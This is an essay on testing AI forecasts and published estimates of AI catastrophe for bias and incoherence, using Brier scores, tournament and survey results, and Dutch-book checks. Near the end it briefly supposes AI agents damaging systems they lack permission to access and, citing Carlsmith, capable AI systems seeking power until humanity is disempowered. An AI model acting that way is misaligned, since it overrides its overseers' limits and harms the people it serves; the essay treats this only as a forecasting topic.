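A survey can show how far apart two groups are, but not which is closer to the truth. For near-term questions, investigators can find out by waiting for the outcome. If company staff and nonprofit staff both forecast in 2022 what AI would achieve by 2025, anyone who kept the forecasts can now check which group erred and in which direction. Applying the result to estimates of catastrophe requires assuming that a group's bias on near-term questions carries over to its estimate of extinction risk.

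### How the scoring works

The investigator collects forecasts that each have a date, a probability and a rule for settling the answer. She records each forecaster's employer and funder on the day of the forecast, since people change jobs. Once the outcomes are in, she gives each question a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it didn't, and computes two numbers:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

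signed error = forecast − outcome

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The signed error can be positive or negative, so it also shows whether forecasts were too high or too low.

In the XPT, participants forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.955 and 0.835, both very poor. Their signed errors are −97.7 and −91.4 points, so both groups expected too little progress. If a forecaster had given a gold medal 97.7% and no system had won one, his Brier score would also be 0.955, because squaring removes the sign, but his signed error would be +97.7 points.

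One question can't establish a bias, because about one in 43 of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3% will still happen. The investigator therefore averages the signed errors over many questions. If a forecaster gives 30% to each of 20 events and six of them happen, her average signed error is zero, even though each forecast was off by at least 30 points.

A good Brier score can also hide a bias, because the score rewards both calibration and resolution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains both terms in its instructions to the models. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose five of ten events happen. Anna gives every event 50%, so her Brier score is 0.25 and her average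 signed error is zero. Ben gives 90% to the five that happen and 30% to the other five. His Brier score is 0.05, far better than Anna's, but his forecasts are 10 points too high on average.

A "yes" also has to indicate the same direction on every question. If it means faster AI progress on one question and slower progress on the next, a consistent lean will cancel out in the average.

When two groups answer the same questions, the gap between their signed errors equals the gap between their forecasts, whatever the outcomes. If company staff give 20% to each of 100 events and nonprofit staff give 50%, their signed errors will differ by 30 points. The outcomes determine the size and direction of each group's error. If 35 of the events happen, company staff were 15 points too low and nonprofit staff were 15 points too high.

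### What the XPT found

The XPT's participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged the groups into mixed teams, which debated the questions again before resubmitting their forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) adds that there were prizes for accuracy on questions due to resolve in 2024 and 2030. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two sides hardly changed each other's forecasts on AI. The final odds that superforecasters and AI experts gave for extinction by 2100 differed by about a factor of eight.

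By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. On four AI outcomes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports these probabilities for what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
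| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The first three rows should be compared with 50%, not 100%. These figures are most naturally read as the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the one achieved, and a well-calibrated forecaster would average 50% on them because results land above her median only half the time. Over the three benchmarks, experts averaged 30% and superforecasters 12%. If the benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 30% or less about one time in eight, and 12% or less about one time in 120. Luck could easily explain the experts' result but not the superforecasters'.

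Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions help explain how experts could do better than superforecasters on AI but no better overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected more technical change than superforecasters in both fields, so they made smaller errors on AI and larger ones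 on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts could therefore come partly from a general enthusiasm for their own subjects, in a period when AI happened to move unusually fast.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The trend is a useful reference for detecting funding bias because it doesn't depend on who employs the forecaster. If company staff forecast above the trend, nonprofit staff forecast below it, and the trend proves more accurate than both, then the company staff's forecasts were too high and the nonprofit staff's were too low.

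The institute also sorted participants into four equal groups by their short-run accuracy and compared their median estimates of long-run risk. The more accurate forecasters did not consistently give low estimates of extinction, so the comparison gives us no reason to trust the low estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. But scores this noisy could hide a real relationship. If luck accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so a correlation that small would usually not reach significance.

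### Expertise is not affiliation

The XPT's split between experts and superforecasters does not test for funding bias, because it does not group forecasters by employer, and superforecasters have employers too. The experts typically worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. An engineer at an AI company and an analyst at a safety nonprofit could both count as AI experts, and if they were biased in opposite directions, their biases would partly cancel out in the expert average.

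No published study appears to score AI forecasts by employer or funder as the procedure above requires. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had enough experts for such a comparison, with 57 industry professionals and 97 research staff at think tanks among its 277 experts. If individual forecasts on a question have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 20 × √(1/57 + 1/97), or about 3.3 points. A consistent gap of 10 points would be easy to detect, and the outcomes would then show which group's forecasts were more accurate, though the institute would still have to ask its panelists who pays them.

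The 2026 study of AI's economic effects also includes forecasts that resolve in 2030. In the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement counts 27 AI industry specialists and 25 AI policy experts among the participants. He suspects that the AI experts forecast higher growth partly because they are "talking your own book", or promoting what they have a stake in. His suspicion is testable because he named the direction of the bias in advance. But the comparison he discusses combines industry and policy people into one group, and a test would have to separate them.

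The closest thing to a score by affiliation is an informal review by Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his account, a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

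We would expect roughly that pattern if companies encourage their leaders to exaggerate what AI can do. We would also expect it if those leaders know more than others about unreleased systems and underestimate how long it takes to finish things, as people running projects often do. Todd's review covers what leaders chose to predict in public, so it doesn't show what ordinary employees of the same companies believed.

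The result of a review of public predictions depends heavily on which ones the reviewer picks. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, and one had come true. The four misses included predictions that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site says it logs the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims fail more often than cautious ones from the same people. A fair count by affiliation would have to include every dated forecast a person made, or a random sample of them.

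Yes-or-no scoring also treats a late success as a failure. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised* (2026) says the forecast "failed utterly" and attributes it to financial incentives. If AI had reached that share a month late, the Brier score would be the same as if it had never reached it. Measuring the delay in months would distinguish a small overestimate from a large one, but would also require agreement on whose code counts.

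Well-known forecasters on the safety side have erred in both directions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and put its arrival around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* now judges that date to be about twenty years too late. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, described progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario had described. Two documents are far too few to estimate a directional bias, but they count against the idea that funding from people worried about AI always produces early dates.

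### Forecasters who were already worried

A survey whose respondents were mostly worried about AI is a closer test of whether worry goes with exaggerated forecasts. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Of the 421 respondents, half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example with human extinction. If such people are worried because they exaggerate how fast AI is moving, their forecasts should have been too high.

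| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
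| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

Only one of the five benchmark forecasts was too high. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that figure, which was at the high end of the growth respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion. Many respondents also gave a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. However, respondents overestimated how much the public would worry by a factor of about three.

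In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The group with later dates did very slightly better, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. This is some evidence against the suspicion that worried people inflate near-term progress. It doesn't test whether nonprofit salaries bias forecasts, because the survey recruited through a newsletter and social media and reported no comparison by employer. It also covers only one year, and people who always predict fast progress will look accurate in a fast year.

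Many respondents expected AI developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny, and Epoch AI thinks this led them to guess too low. The same reasoning may have affected their forecasts of OpenAI's own risk ratings. They gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", and it did. Epoch AI thinks their forecast was low mainly because they underestimated how much language models could help non-experts. But a company's rating of its own models is a poor measure of danger, since a company that wants to reassure people could delay raising the rating even if the risk were just as high.

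Small differences in when people make their forecasts can affect their scores more than differences in outlook. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI found that forecasts made before the announcement were well below the eventual result, while later ones were somewhat above it. If company staff had happened to answer in early December and nonprofit staff in January, a comparison that ignored dates would have found a large difference in bias, with company staff forecasting too low and nonprofit staff too high. Investigators therefore have to match forecasts by date before comparing employers.

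### Forecasts that events have overtaken

LEAP's forecasts give a second look at the same question, with a panel that isn't selected for worry about AI. In November and December 2025, its median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had already solved three.

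Progress on time horizons overtook the panel's forecasts almost as quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of that year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and covered 84% of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year.

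Other forecasts were also too low. Todd predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The actual best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

A list of overtaken forecasts nevertheless exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate progress. Suppose 100 questions ask for the highest score any AI will reach by December, and forecasters are unbiased, so that 50 records end above their forecasts and 50 below. By October, some records have already passed their forecasts, but no forecast can yet be counted as too high, because a record can still rise until the deadline. Every question settled by then will therefore show an underestimate. A fair test counts all 100 questions after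 the deadline.

The order of the groups can also reverse. In 2022, superforecasters expected much less of AI than experts did. In the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster expected a system to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters may have learned more from the intervening years, or the panels may have contained different people. Either way, a group's lean measured in 2022 is weak evidence of its lean four years later.

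### From short-run errors to the risk of catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that superforecasters underestimate extinction because they underestimated AI progress. A rough formula shows how little of the disagreement this could explain:

risk by 2100 = chance of advanced AI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

In 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If the superforecasters in the XPT held the same view, raising the chance of AGI from 80% to 100% would raise their extinction estimate from 0.38% to about 0.48%. The experts' estimate of 3% would still be more than six times as high. An earlier arrival would matter more if it left less time to prepare, because that would raise the chance of extinction once AGI exists. But we can't tell from benchmark scores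 how dangerous a capable system would be.

Some people have judged capability well and harm badly. Thubron reports in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong* that Altman considers his technological predictions roughly right but says he was "pretty wrong" about their social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate many entry-level office jobs much sooner. He erred toward alarm on harm, even though he works for a company that benefits from reassurance. Similarly, Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have a good record on technical progress, but that their predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. Catastrophe depends on how governments and companies react as well as on what AI systems can do.

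Questions about rare harms pose a different problem. Suppose a disaster really has a 5% chance. If it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025, while one who said 1% gets 0.0001, which is better. The forecaster whose estimate is too low therefore gets the better score 95% of the time. With ten independent disasters like this, there is a 60% chance that none happens and that forecaster scores better on every question. The Forecasting Research Institute says this partly explains why the no-change rule did well in the XPT, where many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur.

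Asking many questions helps less than it seems to, because the outcomes are linked. A single advance in language models can raise scores on mathematics, reading and general knowledge at once. Take 38 yes-or-no questions with a typical probability of 30%. If they were independent, the standard error of the average signed error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 38), about 7 points, and a bias of 15 points would be detectable. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the 38 questions would carry as much information as 38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2), or about 4.5 independent ones, and the standard error would rise to about 22 points. The 0.2 is invented, but the 38 XPT questions clearly weren't independent. In the extreme case where the three AI benchmarks in the table were perfectly correlated, a calibrated forecaster would average 12% or less one time in eight, instead of one in 120.

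Evidence of forecasting skill also comes from short horizons. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But the year 2100 was 78 years away when the XPT took place. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record on AGI either, so they have no better claim to skill at that range. The XPT found no link between forecasting skill over three years and views on extinction.

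### Questions that would reveal more

Near-term questions would be more useful if they asked about harms common enough to vary from year to year. An investigator could ask forecasters to predict the total insured losses from cyberattacks carried out mostly by AI, the number of incidents in which an AI agent damaged systems it had no permission to access, or the number of people hospitalised after following a chatbot's medical advice. These figures can come out above or below a forecast, so the lowest forecast doesn't automatically score best. Someone other than the developers should determine the answers. The questions should also cover harms with different causes, so that a single breakthrough doesn't determine every answer.

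Some suitable forecasts already exist. In the survey described in the previous section, 272 experts gave each of 18 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, there would be only about a 15% chance that none of the 18 outcomes happened. If none happens by 2030, that would be evidence that the experts overestimated the risks, but only modest evidence, because the risks share causes and developers may take precautions. If the experts' employers were recorded, the results would also show whose forecasts were furthest off.

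Forecasters who disagree can help choose the questions. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. A question is good for this if the two groups give the event very different probabilities. If the worried group gave a harmful event a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, the result would favour the worried view by four to one if the event happened, and the sceptical view by 1.5 to one if it didn't.

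For questions that will never resolve, investigators can score people's predictions of each other's answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that AI systems with subjective experience will exist by 2040, and what they thought the median answer in their own group would be. AI research and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but the true median was 50%, a signed error of −18 points that can be calculated without waiting until 2040. This error measures how well experts know their colleagues' views, not their knowledge of AI, but it could help to detect self-censorship. If people keep their worries to themselves, their colleagues should underestimate how common those worries are.

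More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Another question, on labour-force participation in rich countries, is closer to a measure of harm, although many things other than AI affect participation. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each, so that question could reveal an error they share but not which group is more accurate.

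The 2030 results will also show whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction from those who forecast badly. To use them to test for funding bias, the institute would need to find out who employed and funded each of the 169 participants in 2022, preferably before the results are known.

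## Checking whether published risk estimates are internally consistent

An investigator can check risk estimates against each other without waiting for outcomes. Estimates are coherent when they follow the rules of probability. If a researcher gives a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 90% chance that it doesn't, at least one of the numbers is wrong whatever the true risk is, because the two should add up to 100%. To treat incoherence as a sign of funding bias, the investigator has to assume that people understood the questions as intended and that honest mistakes would not produce the same pattern.

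### A bet against inconsistent estimates

Four rules cover most published estimates of AI risk:

| Rule | Estimates that break it |
| --- | --- |
| The probabilities of an event and of its opposite sum to 100% | 5% for extinction through AI, 90% for no extinction through AI |
| A narrower event can't be likelier than a broader one that includes it | 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, 5% for extinction through AI in any way |
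| Risk can't fall when the deadline moves later | 8% by 2050, 6% by 2100 |
| An overall estimate equals the average of the estimates for each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid, 12% overall |

Anyone who breaks these rules and bets at the odds they state can lose money for certain. Suppose Clara gives the two estimates in the second row. She should regard $10 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity goes extinct through loss of control, and $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it goes extinct through AI in any way. A bettor sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her, which leaves him $5 ahead. He then can't lose:

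| What happens | First ticket | Second ticket | Bettor's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extinction through AI | 0 | 0 | +$5 |
| Extinction through AI, but not through loss of control | 0 | +$100 | +$105 |
| Extinction through loss of control of AI | −$100 | +$100 | +$5 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the same arithmetic works for any event that includes another, and Brier scores can reveal the same inconsistency without any betting. If Clara changed both estimates to 7.5%, her two Brier scores would have a lower total in all three cases. But the improvement could be as small as 0.00125, and 7.5% may still be far from the truth, since putting both events at 0.1% or both at 60% would be just as coherent.

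### Wording effects in the AI Impacts survey

Clara's two estimates are the medians from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment:

| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
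| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second version is narrower than the first because it excludes catastrophes that people cause using AI they fully control, yet it received higher answers. The third version is also narrower than the first, and its answers were no higher, as consistency requires.

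Each respondent saw only one version, so the violation is in the group's answers, not any one person's. It is still informative because the team assigned the versions at random. If everyone would have given the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one's, its median and mean could be higher only by chance. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The medians in the 2022 survey were also 5% for the broader event and 10% for the narrower one.

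One likely cause is that naming a mechanism makes an outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this kind of error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI. Someone who thinks loss of control is 40% likely, and extinction is 10% likely if control is lost, should answer 4% but would answer 10% with this misreading. Neither explanation involves an employer, and neither shows whether 5% is too low or 10% too high.

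The same survey contains a larger discrepancy, which appears in its means but not its medians. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the question about long-run outcomes, which told respondents to assume that machines will surpass humans at every task. The mean was 16.2% in the basic question about extinction or disempowerment, which made no such assumption. Together, these means suggest that AI would be more dangerous if it never surpassed humans. The median was 5% for both questions.

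Respondents may have counted some kinds of disempowerment as merely "on balance bad", which would remove part of the contradiction. Three of the five long-run outcomes were neutral or good, which may also have reminded respondents of ways things could go well. Because each respondent answered the question about long-run outcomes and one of the three about extinction, AI Impacts could count how many people contradicted themselves.

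The survey's forecasts of AI progress also conflict. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reaches 50% in 2047, but the chance that they will be able to do every *occupation* doesn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

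Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who fears a devastating war could consistently give a later date for occupations. Respondents also had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they expected to be among the last automated, before they answered the question about all occupations. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates.

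When a survey's results depend on how its questions are worded, people can bias their reports of it by choosing which results to quote. Without misquoting the survey, an advocate who wants to alarm readers can cite 10% and 2047, while one who wants to reassure them can cite 5% and 2116.

The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an earlier study by the institute that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, their median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike, their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. The percentage format may have pushed answers up, or the examples may have pulled them down. Grace and colleagues describe the participants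 as college graduates and think AI researchers would be less sensitive to such examples, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

Some people contradict themselves within a single questionnaire. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave an AI milestone a lower probability by a later date than by an earlier one. The team treated these answers as mistakes and removed them. That is a reasonable way to clean data, but someone looking for bias would want to keep them and see who gave them.

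### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

A survey can test the fourth rule, about scenarios, if it asks for the risk in each one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports such forecasts from LEAP, its panel of AI experts, collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

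| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The medians rise with later deadlines, as they should. They also stay below the median for a catastrophe from any cause, which was 15% by 2100 with rapid progress.

Now take one expert whose own answers for 2100 are 2% and 10%, and suppose for simplicity that progress must be either slow or rapid. If she gives rapid progress a probability of *r*, her overall estimate should be:

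overall risk = 2% × (1 − *r*) + 10% × *r*

With *r* at 25%, this comes to 4%. If she says 7% instead, she contradicts herself, because 7% would require *r* to be 62.5%. But an investigator who never asked her for *r* could find an inconsistency only if her overall estimate were below 2% or above 10%. If there were also a middle scenario, the investigator would need to ask for its probability and the risk if it happens.

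The investigator must not run this test on the panel's medians, because each median may come from a different person. Here are three invented experts, all of them coherent:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert A | 90% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Expert B | 20% | 1% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Expert C | 20% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 10% | 9.2% |

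Putting the first three medians into the formula gives an overall risk of 3.6%, far below the actual median of 9.2%. An investigator who treated the medians as one person's beliefs would conclude that the group had exaggerated its overall estimate, although nobody in it made a mistake. Using means also fails, because it would give 10.4% instead of the correct 9%. The comparison of wordings in the AI Impacts survey avoids this problem because if each person's answer for the narrower event is no higher than their answer for the broader one, the same must be true of the medians.

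The institute avoided the mistake when it calculated what share of the total danger experts attribute to AI. It divided each person's estimate for an AI catastrophe by the same person's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of those ratios. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

### When a misread question looks like incoherence

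An investigator cannot use the 23% that the average LEAP expert gave for the rapid scenario in an earlier survey as *r* because, as Bouchard objected, that figure is a predicted share of the panel's votes at the end of 2030, not a probability. The two can differ widely, since a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win the election.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal gives the example of an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

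Answers to the question about vote shares are also hard to interpret. Suppose the same expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Her best answer is 36% under squared-error scoring, which the institute used, but it would be 20% under absolute-error scoring. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how she reads the question and how she expects the institute to score it. At least one panelist, a superforecaster, later said that he had misread the question.

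Such an expert could easily look incoherent. Suppose she estimates the risk at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, and gives rapid progress a 23% chance. Her overall estimate is then 3.8%. An investigator who mistook her vote-share answer of 36% for her probability of rapid progress would expect 4.9% and wrongly conclude that her overall estimate leans toward reassurance.

The institute asked about the panel's vote shares so that it could score the forecasts. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes. As titotal suggests, the institute could also ask for the probability directly and keep the vote-share question for scoring.

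Bouchard also argues that the slow scenario includes too much progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that panelists choose the *best-matching* scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The weighted average used in a consistency check works only if the scenarios cover every possibility. An expert who estimated the risk for the slow scenario exactly as written would leave out worlds in which AI stagnates.

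### Measuring the size of a contradiction

People round their answers, so an investigator needs a way to tell a trivial inconsistency from a serious one. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit that a bettor could guarantee. They treat each forecast as a price in an artificial market. If the forecaster's probability is *a* and the bettor moves the price to *p*, the bettor gains:

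- ln(*p* / *a*) if the event happens
- ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *a*)) if it doesn't

The bettor chooses new prices for all the related questions to maximize his total gain in the worst case. That gain measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and it is zero if they are coherent.

The bettor's best response to Clara's estimates of 10% and 5% is to move both prices to about 7.1%, which guarantees him 0.0093. The paper counts a score as a violation only if it is at least 0.01, roughly the score of someone who gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. A person who gave both medians from the AI Impacts survey would therefore narrowly pass. The measure is stricter near 0 and 100%, where most estimates of extinction lie. Someone who gives an event 5% and its opposite 90% scores 0.0093, while someone who gives them 50% and 45% scores only 0.0025, although both pairs sum to 95%.

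Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on sets of related questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The least consistent models tended to be the least accurate. The correlation between a model's average guaranteed loss and its Brier score was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The check on conditional probabilities had the strongest correlations with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 100% was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Part of the overall correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

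The team also tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them consistent. Their program asks a model several related questions, works out the bettor's prices and returns the corrected answer to the original question. This made the model more consistent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably on other rules, and its accuracy did not reliably improve. The bettor's guaranteed gain is a total over all the related questions, so the corrected answer to any one of them can be worse than the original. For example, if no extinction occurs, Clara's original 5% for the broader event will have been more accurate than the corrected 7.1%.

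A forecaster can also be consistent without knowing anything. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of the paper's checks, including the one that an event's probability and its opposite's add up to 100%. If human forecasters resemble these models, incoherence is a reason to give someone's estimates less weight, but not to move them up or down, because a Brier score doesn't show the direction of an error.

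### Splitting a catastrophe into steps or causes

Some published estimates come from an argument with several premises, which makes them easier to check. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns a probability to each premise in an argument for catastrophe. Its steps, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) compares with its own, include the following:

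- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion.
- Some capable systems whose goals conflict with ours seek power.
- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity.
- That disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe.

The probability that every step in a chain happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Leaving out that assumption can make the result much too low. Suppose two steps each have a 50% chance of happening, and either both happen or neither does. The chance that both happen is 50%, because the second step is certain once the first has happened, but multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%.

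An investigator can compare the product with the same person's direct estimate of the total risk. A product of 12% is consistent with a direct estimate of 20%, because AI might cause a catastrophe in other ways. But if the direct estimate is 5%, the person has given a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one, as Clara did.

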